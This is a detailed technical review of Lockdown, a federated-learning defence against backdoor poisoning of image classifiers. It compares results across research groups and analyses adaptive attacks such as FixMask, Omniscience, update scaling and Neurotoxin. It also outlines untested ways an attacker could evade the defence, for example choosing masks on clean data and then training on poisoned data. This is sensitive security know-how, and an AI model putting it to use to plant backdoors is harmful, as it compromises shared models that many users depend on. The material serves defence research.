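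On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, this method reached 85.3% accuracy without attackers, almost the same as FedAvg's 85.4%. With 10% of clients malicious, its accuracy fell to 79.0%, compared with 58.8% for Multi-Krum and 56.3% for trimmed mean. With 20% malicious, it fell to 69.5%. But Mozaffari and colleagues designed and tested the method against attackers who want to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor attacker would instead try to promote a few connections that honest clients rank near the middle, and overall accuracy would be a poor measure of whether the attack worked.

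### What the server has to see

The masks that Lockdown's clients send to the server may reveal private information. An honest client's mask could expose a distinctive pattern in its data, just as an attacker's mask exposed the plus sign in the experiment with handwritten digits.

However, fusion needs only the number of clients that hold each parameter, not their individual masks. Secure aggregation could in principle supply that count, as well as the averaged changes if each client applied its own mask before sending them. But the server wouldn't know which part of the model each client held, so it would have to send every parameter to everyone. That would lose the saving on downloads and let attackers see the whole model.

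Cheating would also be harder to catch. A single client could enter 20 instead of 1 for a parameter in its mask, and fusion would keep that parameter even if no other client did. Clients would need to prove, without revealing their masks, that every entry was zero or one and that they had changed no parameters outside the mask.

Panda and colleagues sketch a simpler proof of this kind for SparseFed, which shows only that an update is within the size limit. They didn't build it, but they estimate that a phone could produce one in under thirty seconds and that the server could check a hundred in about two milliseconds. A proof for Lockdown would have to cover millions of separate mask entries.

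SparseFed needs nothing else from individual clients, so it is the easiest of these methods to combine with secure aggregation. RLR and federated rank learning also work from totals, of signs and of ranks, but the server would need proof that each client's signs or ranks were valid. The invariant aggregator is the hardest to adapt because a trimmed mean requires sorting the clients' individual values, which a total doesn't contain. Panda and colleagues point out that some real deployments avoid secure aggregation because of its overhead. In those deployments, the server could run any of these rules directly.

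## What the tests show

When Huang and colleagues introduced Lockdown in 2023, they tested it over 200 training rounds with forty simulated clients, all of which took part in every round. Four were malicious and poisoned half of their own data. On CIFAR-10, Lockdown cut the attack success rate from 66.1% to 7.1% with IID data and from 86.4% to 3.4% with non-IID data, and lowered benign accuracy by 0.9 and 2.7 points respectively. Other groups have since got similar results in similar conditions, but Lockdown did much worse when they changed the network, let only some clients take part in each round, or used many more attackers.

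### The original tests

With Lockdown, the model classified 83.7% of triggered images correctly with IID data and 82.2% with non-IID data, up from 32.9% and 13.0% under FedAvg. The low ASR therefore wasn't a result of the model giving triggered images some other wrong label.

On IID data, RLR and Krum stopped the attack slightly better than Lockdown, each with an ASR of 4.3%, but RLR lowered benign accuracy to 86.3% and Krum lowered it to 76.4%. On non-IID data, Lockdown had a lower ASR and higher benign accuracy than either. RLR had an ASR of 29.5% and an accuracy of 72.9%, while Krum had an ASR of 11.1% and an accuracy of 43.4%.

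Huang and colleagues ran the same attack on three other image sets:

| Dataset and network | Data | Benign accuracy, FedAvg (%) | Benign accuracy, Lockdown (%) | ASR, FedAvg (%) | ASR, Lockdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | IID | 90.0 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 4.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | non-IID | 89.2 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-9 | IID | 70.0 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 1.9 |
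| CIFAR-100, ResNet-9 | non-IID | 67.7 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 2.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, modified ResNet-9 | IID | 12.7 | 9.4 | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, modified ResNet-9 | non-IID | 12.1 | 9.6 | 96.5 | 3.1 |

The Tiny-ImageNet results are weak evidence about a usable model, because even the undefended network classified only about one image in eight correctly across the dataset's 200 classes. With IID data, Lockdown reduced that accuracy by about a quarter. A better-trained network can be far more accurate on these images. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) reached 45.4% accuracy with no defence.

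Lockdown also worked against other attacks on CIFAR-10. The distributed attack, which splits the trigger among the attackers, reached an ASR of 2.5% with IID data and 2.0% with non-IID data. An attack whose trigger is a faint wave across the whole image reached 4.6% and 2.0%, and Neurotoxin reached 2.6% and 1.8%. Huang and colleagues added norm clipping to Lockdown for attackers who multiplied their updates by five, so the 3.2% they reported doesn't show how well Lockdown works alone. They also give the same three figures for IID and non-IID data in that test, including a benign accuracy of 89.9%. That would be higher than the 88.8% FedAvg reached on non-IID data without any defence, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. All these attackers followed the mask rules, but two attacks that break the rules defeated Lockdown's default version.

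The results with more attackers are less impressive than Huang and colleagues suggest. They write that ASR stayed consistently low as the malicious share rose to 40%, or 16 of the 40 clients, but also that the smallest reduction from FedAvg at that share was 30%. If they mean percentage points, and if undefended ASR was at least the 66.1% that four attackers achieved, the attack would still have succeeded on more than a third of triggered images. RLR did worse, reducing ASR by at most 10%, and Krum did not reduce it at all.

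### Where other groups agree

Four groups have tested Lockdown while proposing their own defences: Obioma and colleagues; Wilkerson and colleagues; Xu, Zhang and Hu, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025); and Tan, Li and colleagues, in *DoBlock* (2026). Xu, Zhang and Hu had earlier proposed the individual-unlearning method. Their newer defence, AlignIns, filters out updates whose direction looks unusual.

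The data in the table below are IID except in the last two rows. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy in runs without an attack. Their other figures, except in the sampling test, are averages over three attacks at two levels of poisoning.

| Test | Clients | Data and network | Benign accuracy, FedAvg / Lockdown (%) | ASR, FedAvg / Lockdown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 20, 4 malicious | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 89.5 / 88.6 | 61.7 / 6.9 |
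| Obioma and colleagues | 10 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.4 / 88.1 | 92.8 / 6.4 |
| Wilkerson and colleagues | 10, 1 malicious | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 85.1 / 85.1 | 43.2 / 6.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 20, 4 malicious | CIFAR-100, VGG-9 | 64.3 / 62.9 | 97.5 / 27.4 |
| Wilkerson and colleagues | 10, 1 malicious | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-style | 93.4 / 89.9 | 100.0 / 69.0 |
| Wilkerson and colleagues | 10, 1 malicious | CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 79.5 / 53.7 | 91.0 / 69.5 |
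| Wilkerson and colleagues, distributed attack | 40, 4 malicious | CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 78.7 / 13.6 | 66.0 / 84.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, client sampling | 100, 20 per round | CIFAR-10 | not given / 83.5 | not given / 99.99 |
| Tan and colleagues | 20, 8 malicious | Digits, small network | 82.0 / 53.6 | 99.4 / 32.1 |
| Tan and colleagues | 20, 8 malicious | PACS, ResNet-18 | 85.8 / 39.0 | 100.0 / 54.0 |

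The first three rows are good evidence that the original CIFAR-10 result is real. Three groups using different numbers of clients all found an ASR between 6% and 7%, close to the original 7.1%, and almost no loss of accuracy. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the supplement to the AlignIns paper gives an average ASR of 5.2%, and Obioma and colleagues found 10.8%.

These groups had little reason to exaggerate Lockdown's performance. In the ResNet-9 test by Wilkerson and colleagues, Lockdown had a lower ASR and higher accuracy than either version of their own defence, the better of which had an ASR of 8.3% and an accuracy of 78.2%. Lockdown reduced the ASR by less in this test than in the others because the undefended attack succeeded only 43.2% of the time.

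### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The 27.4% average on CIFAR-100 combines Neurotoxin, which stayed below 1%, with BadNet and the distributed attack, which averaged 40.7%. Neurotoxin reached over 93% against undefended FedAvg, so the attack itself worked. Huang and colleagues had predicted that Lockdown would be strong against Neurotoxin, because Neurotoxin steers attackers towards parameters that honest clients don't use, and fusion deletes those parameters. These results fit that prediction, but Xu and colleagues didn't look at which parameters the attackers held.

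Even so, 27.4% was the lowest average among the existing defences that Xu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100. The next best, RFA, averaged 33.0%, and RLR averaged 52.5%. Only AlignIns did better, at 0.6%, which was about the same as their result for a model trained by honest clients alone.

The number of classes can't be the whole reason for Lockdown's weaker result, since Huang and colleagues measured an ASR of only 1.9% on the same dataset. Compared with their test, Xu and colleagues used half as many clients, twice the share of attackers, half as many rounds and a different network. The client numbers don't explain the result either, because Lockdown worked well on CIFAR-10 with the same twenty clients and four attackers. The most likely cause is therefore the network, perhaps combined with the harder task or the shorter training. Running VGG-9 on CIFAR-10 would help separate these possibilities.

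On Tiny-ImageNet, the AlignIns supplement reports an ASR of 72.1% for BadNet and 0.3% for Neurotoxin. The original paper reports only 3.3% for BadNet. The model in the AlignIns test classified about 35% of triggered images correctly, so it had clearly learned much more than the one Huang and colleagues trained. Their low ASR may therefore not hold for a working model.

The CIFAR results also cast doubt on the idea that Lockdown does better when attackers poison more of their data. Xu and colleagues ran each attack with 30% and 50% of the attackers' data poisoned. Excluding Neurotoxin, this gives eight comparisons across the two CIFAR datasets, IID and non-IID. ASR rose with heavier poisoning in five and fell in three. Some of the changes were large. On IID CIFAR-100, ASR fell from 55.2% to 24.1% for BadNet but rose from 34.4% to 49.0% for the distributed attack.

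### When only some clients take part

Lockdown failed worst when Xu and colleagues simulated 100 clients and had the server choose 20 at random each round. BadNet's attack success rate under Lockdown was 99.99% with IID data and 99.92% with non-IID data. In the same test, AlignIns kept the rate to 0.9% and 1.9%, and RLR kept it to 4.7% and 14.1%, although RLR's accuracy was very poor.

This matters because client sampling is normal when the clients are phones. A few hospitals or banks could all take part in every round, as Lockdown's original tests assume, but millions of phones can't.

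Xu and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. Training less often limits how much a client can change its mask, but that doesn't seem to be enough to explain a complete failure. At the default swap rate, a client that takes part in one round out of five over 150 rounds can replace about 0.6% of its mask in a layer with a density of 0.25. In the original tests, Lockdown still worked when clients could replace only 0.4%.

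The fusion threshold is a more likely explanation. Lockdown's default is 20 votes, half of the original 40 clients. Xu and colleagues normally made 20% of clients malicious, which would be 20 out of 100 here. If they kept the default threshold, the attackers would need no honest votes to save a parameter from deletion. The same problem would arise if they set the threshold to half of the clients in each round, as Wilkerson and colleagues did in their tests, because 10 votes would then be enough. With a threshold of 50, the attackers would need 30 of the 80 honest clients to vote with them.

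Xu and colleagues don't state which threshold they used, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test. They also don't report a FedAvg result with sampling, so it isn't clear whether Lockdown merely failed to help or made the attack stronger. Without sampling, the same attack on FedAvg reached 67.6% with IID data and 86.3% with non-IID data.

A second test of Lockdown, with only some of the clients taking part in each round, would be valuable. Obioma and colleagues sampled ten of 100 clients per round in most of their experiments, but they included Lockdown only in the experiment that had ten clients in total, all of which took part in every round.

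### Small networks

Wilkerson and colleagues conclude from their AlexNet-style and LeNet-style results that Lockdown is unsuited to small models because its consensus mechanism is less reliable in them. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done, for example, by making one of the networks wider and keeping everything else the same.

Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Huang and colleagues also used a LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, but their ASR with IID data was 4.4%, compared with 69.0% for Wilkerson and colleagues. The two tests differed in several ways. Wilkerson and colleagues had ten clients instead of forty, and their attacker tried only to make the model label sandals as sneakers. A backdoor between two such similar classes may be easier to plant and may need fewer parameters of its own. RLR did stop this attack completely.

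The AlexNet-style network has a different problem, which may come from the way Lockdown divides the mask among layers. Wilkerson and colleagues give the network's size as 536,768 weights. A common small design with three convolutional and three fully connected layers has exactly this number, so it is probably the one they used. Applying the ERK formula to it at the default density gives these shares:

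| Layer | Weights | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 to 64 channels | 1,728 | 100% |
| Convolution, 64 to 128 channels | 73,728 | 16% |
| Convolution, 128 to 256 channels | 294,912 | 8% |
| Fully connected, 1,024 to 128 | 131,072 | 54% |
| Fully connected, 128 to 256 | 32,768 | 72% |
| Classifier, 256 to 10 classes | 2,560 | 100% |

The largest convolutional layer, which has more than half of the network's weights, keeps only 8% of them. In ResNet-9, no layer keeps less than about 18%. Thinning the convolutions this heavily might well explain why accuracy fell by almost 26 points. Clients also share most of the fully connected layers, so the masks there provide little isolation. If this is the cause, a different allocation between layers might fix Lockdown on this network without enlarging it.

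A less likely cause is that the researchers misread the "sparsity" setting and masked too little of the model. That would have let the attack succeed but preserved accuracy, and the same researchers got good results on ResNet-9.

The distributed attack on this network had an even worse ASR, 84.2%, but that probably doesn't measure a backdoor. The model's accuracy was 13.6%, barely above chance, and a model that labels most images "horse" has a very high ASR even without a trigger. The attack targeted images of dogs, so Wilkerson and colleagues could have checked by measuring how often the model labeled clean dog images "horse".

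Lockdown's training evidently went wrong in the test with forty clients, where it reached 13.6% accuracy and FedAvg reached 78.7%. With batches of 256 images, each client took about ten training steps per round. In the test with ten clients, each client had four times as much data and took about forty steps, and Lockdown reached 53.7%. FedAvg's accuracy was nearly the same in both tests. A heavily masked network may have needed more training than it got with forty clients.

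### Mixed image styles and many attackers

Tan and colleagues made the task harder in another way, by giving clients images from different sources so that the same class looked different across clients. They used two image collections. Digits combines two sets of handwritten digits with photographed house numbers and computer-generated digits, and PACS combines paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven classes. They also made eight of the twenty clients malicious, two in every group of five that shared a source.

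Lockdown lost 28 points of accuracy on Digits and 47 on PACS. But its average attack success rate (ASR) on Digits was 32.1%, slightly lower than that of any other existing defence tested, while AlignIns reached 62.3%. On PACS, Lockdown's ASR was 54.0%, and three other defences had lower rates, the lowest being 12.0%. When the attackers split the trigger between them, Lockdown's ASR was 34.3% on Digits and 16.4% on PACS, and its accuracy was even lower.

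The Digits average combines very different results. ASR was 4.3% and 6.0% on the two handwritten sets, 46.3% on the generated digits and 71.8% on the house numbers. Accuracy on the generated digits was only 22.9%, so part of the attack's apparent success there may again come from the model no longer working properly. That explanation is less convincing for the house numbers, because the model classified half of them correctly without the trigger.

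Tan and colleagues say existing defences fail because differences between image sources make honest clients' updates look less alike. This is a reasonable explanation for Lockdown's lost accuracy, since honest clients working with sketches would probably choose different parameters from those working with photographs, and fusion would delete many of them. But the main experiments combine mixed sources with a 40% share of attackers, so they can't show how much each contributed to the ASR. In the AlignIns supplement's tests on ordinary CIFAR-10 data, Lockdown roughly matched AlignIns when attackers were few but failed when they made up 30% of clients. The attackers in those tests either doubled their updates or kept them within a set distance of the shared model. A large share of attackers may therefore be enough to defeat Lockdown even when image styles don't differ.

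The timing of the attack could also have made a difference. Tan and colleagues had the malicious clients behave honestly for the first 100 of 200 rounds. At Lockdown's default settings, clients have made more than 80% of their swaps by then, so the attackers would have chosen most of their parameters using clean data. Obioma and colleagues generally began their CIFAR-10 attacks after 2,000 rounds of ordinary training, and Lockdown still did well, but they don't say whether its masks were already in use during those rounds.

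The threshold is uncertain here too. Tan and colleagues say every baseline used its recommended settings. If that meant the default threshold of 20 votes, fusion would have kept only the parameters that all 20 clients held, so a single client could have deleted any parameter by dropping it. This is another possible reason for the low accuracy.

### How reliable the comparisons are

Each of the four groups was promoting its own defence and had less reason to tune Lockdown as carefully. Huang and colleagues had the same incentive when they tested RLR and Krum. The risk of poor tuning is greatest when a test differs a lot from the one a method's default settings were chosen for, and Lockdown failed in tests of this kind.

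All five groups report only one figure per result for Lockdown, with no range across repeated runs. Lian and colleagues ran each of their own set-ups with five random seeds, and in several the backdoor took hold with some seeds but not others. A single run in such a setting could give a very high or a very low ASR. This casts little doubt on the main CIFAR-10 result, which several groups obtained independently, but the individual CIFAR-100 figures could easily be unrepresentative.

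Reported averages can also be wrong. The AlignIns supplement gives an average attack success rate of 21.7% for Lockdown on non-IID CIFAR-100, but the six results beside it average 16.9%.

Lian and colleagues also examined how fifteen papers from leading conferences used the distributed attack, including those on Lockdown and AlignIns. Four didn't report how many clients carried it out, and eight didn't say whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server sampled them. Lian and colleagues put Lockdown in both groups, which seems a little harsh, because Huang and colleagues used four attackers by default, divided the trigger into four pieces, and included every client in every round of their algorithm.

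None of the fifteen papers tested whether a single piece of the trigger still worked. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, models trained on separate pieces typically responded to the most effective single piece 86% as often as to the whole trigger. A defence could disable the whole trigger but leave a piece working. That is unlikely in Lockdown's ResNet-9 tests, where even the whole trigger succeeded only about 2% of the time, but testing each piece separately would be simple.

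A larger gap is that Lockdown's published results in all these papers come from fixed trigger patterns, which are easier to defend against than triggers the attacker optimises. The AlignIns supplement and Obioma and colleagues both report tests with optimised triggers, but those tests did not include Lockdown.

### Traffic and running time

In the original set-up, Lockdown cuts each client's traffic from 53 MB to about 13 MB per round, counting uploads and downloads but not the masks.

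Huang and colleagues wanted a defence that needed no more computation than ordinary training, but Lockdown doesn't yet achieve this. When Wilkerson and colleagues timed six methods on two networks, Lockdown had the slowest rounds. They attribute this to its masked training, pruning and consensus checks, but didn't time these steps separately. The final fusion happens only once in the original algorithm, so it should add little to the average round time unless Wilkerson and colleagues also ran it during training to test the model.

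The search for new parameters probably adds more overhead. Each round, it requires an extra pass over each client's data on top of two ordinary training passes, which increases computation by roughly half. The AlignIns supplement points out that this extra work falls on the clients, which are often the weakest machines in the system. AlignIns instead adds about 0.13 seconds per round on the server.

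Masking sets three quarters of the weights to zero, but this doesn't speed up computation on ordinary hardware, which takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that current acceleration techniques work only if at most two of every four neighbouring values are nonzero, and that Lockdown's masks don't follow this pattern. In a layer where a client holds a random quarter of the weights, about one in twenty groups of four would break the rule. Making the masks fit the pattern might therefore take only modest changes in the large layers, but the layers that clients hold whole would run no faster.

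Whether Lockdown saves time overall depends on connection speed. The timings by Wilkerson and colleagues come from a simulation on a single graphics processor, where sending a model takes almost no time. On a 10-megabit connection, sending 39 MB less would save each client about half a minute per round, which could easily outweigh the extra computation. On a fast link between two data centres, the saving would be negligible, so the extra computation would make Lockdown slower overall.

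## Attackers who disobey or know the masks

In most of the tests so far, malicious clients poisoned their data but otherwise followed Lockdown's rules. A real attacker has no reason to follow them, so Huang and colleagues designed two attacks on their own defence. Lockdown failed against both with its default settings.

### What the server can check

The server can confine each client's changes to the mask that client has reported. With little extra computation, it could also count the ones in each layer of the mask to confirm that the density is right, and compare each mask with the client's previous one to confirm that the client hasn't swapped more parameters than the schedule allows. The published algorithm includes neither check, but the server already has the information for both.

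The server has to trust that the client chose its mask honestly. An honest client adds the parameters with the largest gradients on its own data, and the server can't recompute those gradients without the data. The server could check that the dropped parameters were the smallest of the values the client returned, but this wouldn't help much because a dishonest client can return any values that make its choice look right.

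Lockdown depends on this unverified choice because fusion removes a backdoor only if the attackers built it on parameters that most honest clients don't hold.

### Refusing to swap

In the first attack, *FixMask*, malicious clients keep the starting mask throughout training instead of searching for new parameters. This takes less work than following the rules and requires no information about anyone else. In the second, *Omniscience*, the attackers know which parameters will survive fusion and change only those. Huang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with four attackers among forty clients. The first row below repeats the main result for attackers who follow the rules.

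| Attack and setting | IID benign accuracy (%) | IID ASR (%) | Non-IID benign accuracy (%) | Non-IID ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, rules followed | 90.1 | 7.1 | 86.1 | 3.4 |
| FixMask | 89.9 | 63.5 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Omniscience | 89.3 | 44.7 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| FixMask, swap rate 0.1 | 88.5 | 3.5 | 85.7 | 4.6 |
| FixMask, swap rate 0.1, separate starting masks | 88.5 | 5.8 | 86.9 | 3.7 |

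Under plain FedAvg, the same four attackers reached 66.1% with IID data and 86.4% with non-IID data. FixMask therefore almost cancels the defence.

The five-client example shows why. All the clients start with parameters 1 to 4. The four honest clients drop parameter 4 and add parameter 5, as before, but the malicious client keeps 1, 2, 3 and 4. Parameters 1, 2 and 3 get five votes each, parameter 5 gets four and parameter 4 gets one. With a threshold of three, fusion deletes parameter 4 but keeps 1, 2 and 3, which the malicious client has been training on poisoned images. When the malicious client followed the rules, it added parameter 8, came to rely on it for the trigger and lost it at the end. Under FixMask it never adds parameter 8, so it has to build the backdoor in parameters that mostly survive.

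In the real model, the attackers keep even more, because nearly all of the starting mask survives fusion at the default swap rate.

FixMask also helps explain why Lockdown works against obedient attackers. Those attackers still hold at least 96% of their starting mask at the end of training, and they train it on poisoned images in every round. They differ from FixMask attackers only in the few parameters they swap, yet their ASR is 56 points lower with IID data and 83 points lower with non-IID data. Honest clients swap parameters in both cases, so the protection must come from the attackers' own swaps, which lead them to put an essential part of the backdoor where fusion will delete it. Lockdown at its default settings therefore relies more on attackers swapping parameters than on confining them, and an attacker can evade it by keeping its mask fixed.

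A server could easily spot a client whose mask never changes, since an honest ResNet-9 client initially swaps about 650 parameters per round. But the attacker could just as easily avoid detection by swapping some parameters it doesn't need. Under the default schedule, it would lose at most about 4% of its mask in a typical large layer.

### Whether the winning parameters can stay secret

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Lockdown can't defend against Omniscience, and they offer no fix. They argue that the attack would be very hard to carry out, because the attacker would need either the final consensus mask or the other clients' masks, and Lockdown sends each client only part of the model. They call inferring the consensus mask "challenging, if not impossible" and place the attack in their strong threat model, where the attacker has inside information.

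That is hard to reconcile with a starting mask that every client knows and that barely changes. If an attacker guesses that fusion will keep this mask, at least 92% of the guessed parameters will survive in a layer with a density of 0.25, and at least 89% in the two largest layers of the standard ResNet-9. The guess also misses little, because a parameter outside the starting mask needs twenty clients to add it. Forty clients that can each replace 4% of their masks can add at most 8% of a mask (40 × 4% / 20).

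FixMask amounts to acting on this guess. It did at least as well as Omniscience, with an ASR of 63.5% against 44.7% on IID data, so the secret information seems to have given attackers no advantage. Both kinds of attacker write to nearly the same parameters, so the 19-point gap probably comes from chance or from a detail of how Huang and colleagues implemented Omniscience. Two other nearly identical set-ups in the same paper differed by 16 points.

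The non-IID figures can't settle the matter, because the two attacks have the same three results there, including a backdoor accuracy of 13.1%. This suggests that someone copied one row over the other, as may also have happened with the paper's scaling results. Either attack could plausibly have produced the repeated figures, so it isn't clear which attack's results are missing.

Attackers can also learn something from the values the server sends back. The server divides the clients' total change by $M$, and attackers know their own changes. For a parameter $j$ that they hold in two successive rounds, they can work out the honest clients' total:

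$$\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \Delta_i[j] = M\left(w_{t+1}[j] - w_t[j]\right) - \sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \Delta_i[j]$$

Here $\Delta_i[j]$ is client $i$'s change to the parameter, which is zero if the parameter is outside its mask. Suppose the malicious client in the example receives parameter 8 as 0.20 and returns it as 0.70. If it receives 0.30 in the next round, the parameter has moved by 0.10, which is the client's own change of 0.50 divided by five, so almost certainly no honest client holds the parameter. Attackers can use this to find the parameters that only they hold, which are the ones fusion will delete, but not to learn how many votes a parameter has.

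Finally, anyone who receives the deployed model can see which parameters won, because fusion sets the losing ones to zero. That comes too late for an attack on the same training run. But if the server later retrains from the same random seed on similar data, the old winners will be a good guide to the new ones.

### Two repairs

Huang and colleagues propose stopping FixMask with either a much higher swap rate or separate starting masks for different clients. Raising the initial swap rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 cut the attack's success rate to 3.5% with IID data and 4.6% with non-IID data.

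At this rate, a client in a layer with a density of 0.25 at first replaces 40% of its mask every round. Honest clients soon drop much of the starting mask, and attackers who keep it lose the votes that protected them. If the four honest clients in the example ended with parameters 3, 5, 6 and 7, the malicious client would be the only one with parameters 1, 2 and 4, and only its poisoned training of parameter 3 would survive.

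The evidence for separate starting masks is weaker than Huang and colleagues imply. They present the masks as an alternative to faster swapping but tested them only in combination with it, so the effect of separate masks alone is unknown. When they added separate masks to faster swapping, ASR rose from 3.5% to 5.8% with IID data and fell from 4.6% to 3.7% with non-IID data. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Separate masks probably couldn't work alone at the default settings, because fusion would delete nearly everything if forty independent masks hardly changed.

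Faster swapping lowered benign accuracy in the FixMask tests by 1.4 points with IID data and 1.1 with non-IID data. In the ordinary BadNet tests, it lowered benign accuracy by 3.1 and 2.4 points, respectively. Clients would also have to send complete masks for much of the training, because so many entries would change that sending only the changes would save nothing.

In their security analysis, Huang and colleagues write that Lockdown can defend against all the attacks they tested that alter the training program, but this is true only of the repaired version. Their main results report accuracy for the default version, which FixMask defeats. Anyone deploying Lockdown against clients that control their own software should start with the higher swap rate and expect the lower accuracy.

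The repair also relies on attackers' masks not moving with the honest clients' masks. But a client can use different data for choosing its mask and for training, so an attacker could choose its mask on clean images, as an honest client would, and then train on poisoned ones. Its mask would move with the honest clients' masks at any swap rate, and the server would detect nothing unusual. This attack needs no inside information either. Huang and colleagues did not try it. They also did not report results for Omniscience at the higher swap rate, which would show how much damage a well-informed attacker could still do.

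This weakness may be hard to remove, because the fused model is accurate only if honest clients with similar data choose similar parameters. An attacker with similar data can run the same procedure and will tend to choose those parameters too. The more reliably honest clients agree, the easier their choices are to predict. The choices should be harder to predict when clients' data differ a lot, but that is also when Lockdown loses the most accuracy. Even then, colluding attackers could improve their predictions by comparing their masks and favouring the parameters that several of them chose on clean data.

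### How much a client can write

A mask entry is either zero or one, so it determines whether a client may change a parameter but doesn't limit the size of the change. Attackers can therefore scale their updates just as they can under FedAvg. If four of the forty clients multiply the same change by ten, their updates add up to forty times that change, which cancels the division by forty.

This is why Huang and colleagues added norm clipping to Lockdown in their scaling test. With a limit of $C$, clipping changes an update $\Delta$ to

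$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta\|_2}\right)$$

Combining clipping with masking makes sense because clipping limits the size of an update and masking limits which parameters it can change. But clipping limits only the update's overall length, so an attacker can still change a few parameters by a large amount. An update of length $C$ spread evenly over $k$ parameters moves each by $C/\sqrt{k}$. A Lockdown client that spreads its update evenly over 1% of its 1.64 million parameters can therefore move each one ten times as far as if it had used them all.

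Clipping is also weak against attackers who stay just within the limit. In CIFAR-10 tests with four attackers among a hundred clients, Lian and colleagues combined clipping with a small amount of random noise, and the attack success rate was still 71.5%. Stronger noise would have suppressed more of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on clean images.

FixMask succeeded with updates of ordinary size, so clipping would have done little against it. An attacker could do more damage by keeping the starting mask and enlarging its updates up to the clipping limit. Huang and colleagues note that attackers could combine methods but leave this to future work, so their results don't cover this case.

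### Why Neurotoxin fared badly

The Neurotoxin attack, which avoids the parameters that honest clients change most, is meant for attackers who take part in only a few rounds. Against Lockdown, its attack success rate stayed below 3%.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why Lockdown resists Neurotoxin. First, Lockdown sends each client only part of the model, so the attacker can't see which parameters change most. This restriction didn't affect their results, because they assumed that the attacker had obtained the server's update some other way. Second, fusion deletes the little-used parameters that Neurotoxin targets.

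The second reason is more convincing. Under FedAvg, an attacker benefits from changing parameters that few other clients update, because nobody will undo the changes, but Lockdown removes parameters that few clients hold because they get too few votes. Neurotoxin's low ASR is therefore weak evidence of how Lockdown would perform against an attacker who knows the defence, since that attacker would look for parameters that many clients hold.

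A parameter can get many votes and still change very little, though, because at the default swap rate honest clients keep most of the starting mask whether or not they use it. An attacker who kept that mask and applied Neurotoxin's idea only within it would change parameters that honest training rarely disturbs and that fusion will keep. The attacker could identify these parameters by comparing the values it received in successive rounds, without seeing the rest of the model. This attack would combine Neurotoxin's durability with FixMask's protection from fusion, and so be a much harder test than Neurotoxin alone.

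An attacker may not need many parameters. Foroughi and colleagues report that attacks concentrated in a small part of the network can evade existing defences while preserving accuracy on the main task.

### Taking the choice away from clients

FixMask works because clients choose their own masks and run their own training. As one remedy, Huang and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware to make every client run the prescribed program. This would rule out FixMask, scaled updates and any attack that uses different data for choosing the mask and for training.

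The protected program wouldn't control the data, so the owner could still supply poisoned images, and could change them over time if the program rereads them each round. An attacker could supply clean images during the first hundred rounds, when clients make more than 80% of their swaps, and poisoned ones afterwards. Its mask would then be nearly the same as an honest client's, and the program would have run as intended. Tan and colleagues used this schedule in tests where Lockdown did poorly, although the mixed image styles and the large share of attackers may have been the main causes. To prevent this attack, the program would have to fix each client's dataset at the start, which is reasonable for a hospital's archive but not for a phone that collects new photographs every day.

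Trusted hardware also requires every client to have a suitable device, and protected environments often have little memory for training a neural network. A few organisations using similar servers could meet these requirements more easily than millions of people with different phones.

The server could instead assign the masks itself. Clients would then have no search to skip or falsify, and the server could enforce the restriction completely. But counting votes from the masks would then reveal nothing about the clients' data, because the server would have chosen the masks itself. Lockdown with a swap rate of zero, where every client keeps the mask the server gave it, is a version of this and offered little protection. If each client got a different mask, four colluding attackers could together reach more than 60% of the model. Server-assigned masks might still be useful in a defence that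 finds the backdoor in some other way, but they can't replace the search in Lockdown.

### How other defences fared against informed attackers

Like Lockdown, many other defences fail against attackers who know how they work. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker full information before it had to submit its update: the server's combining rule, the rule's settings and every honest client's update. They reason that a defence that survives this attacker should also survive any weaker one.

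They designed attacks for thirteen defences, not including Lockdown, and ran them against seven. The table below shows the smallest number of malicious clients out of twenty that broke each tested defence on CIFAR-10. It omits a variant of median of means that gave almost the same result as the original. The results are averages over three runs.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed | ASR (%) | Benign accuracy (%) |
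|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6 | 83.0 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | 78.9 |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 1 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | 82.2 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | 76.2 |

The attacker needed to know only the limit to beat norm clipping, because it scaled its update to exactly the permitted length. To beat Krum, it used the honest updates to simulate the server's selection and searched for the most harmful update that Krum would still choose. Real attackers would rarely have the honest updates, so the Krum result mostly describes the worst case.

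For the remaining six defences, Fenaux and colleagues argued from their existing results. They expect their attack on AlignIns to work, for example, because it follows the same principles as the attacks that beat Krum and Multi-Metrics. That is plausible, but AlignIns did better than Lockdown in several earlier comparisons, and an untested attack isn't enough to show that AlignIns is broken.

An attacker with full information would very likely have beaten Lockdown. It could read the honest clients' masks, pick the parameters with enough votes to survive, and write only to those. Omniscience does this, and Huang and colleagues' version succeeded on IID data with a tenth of the clients malicious and no scaling. At the default settings, FixMask succeeds without that much information.

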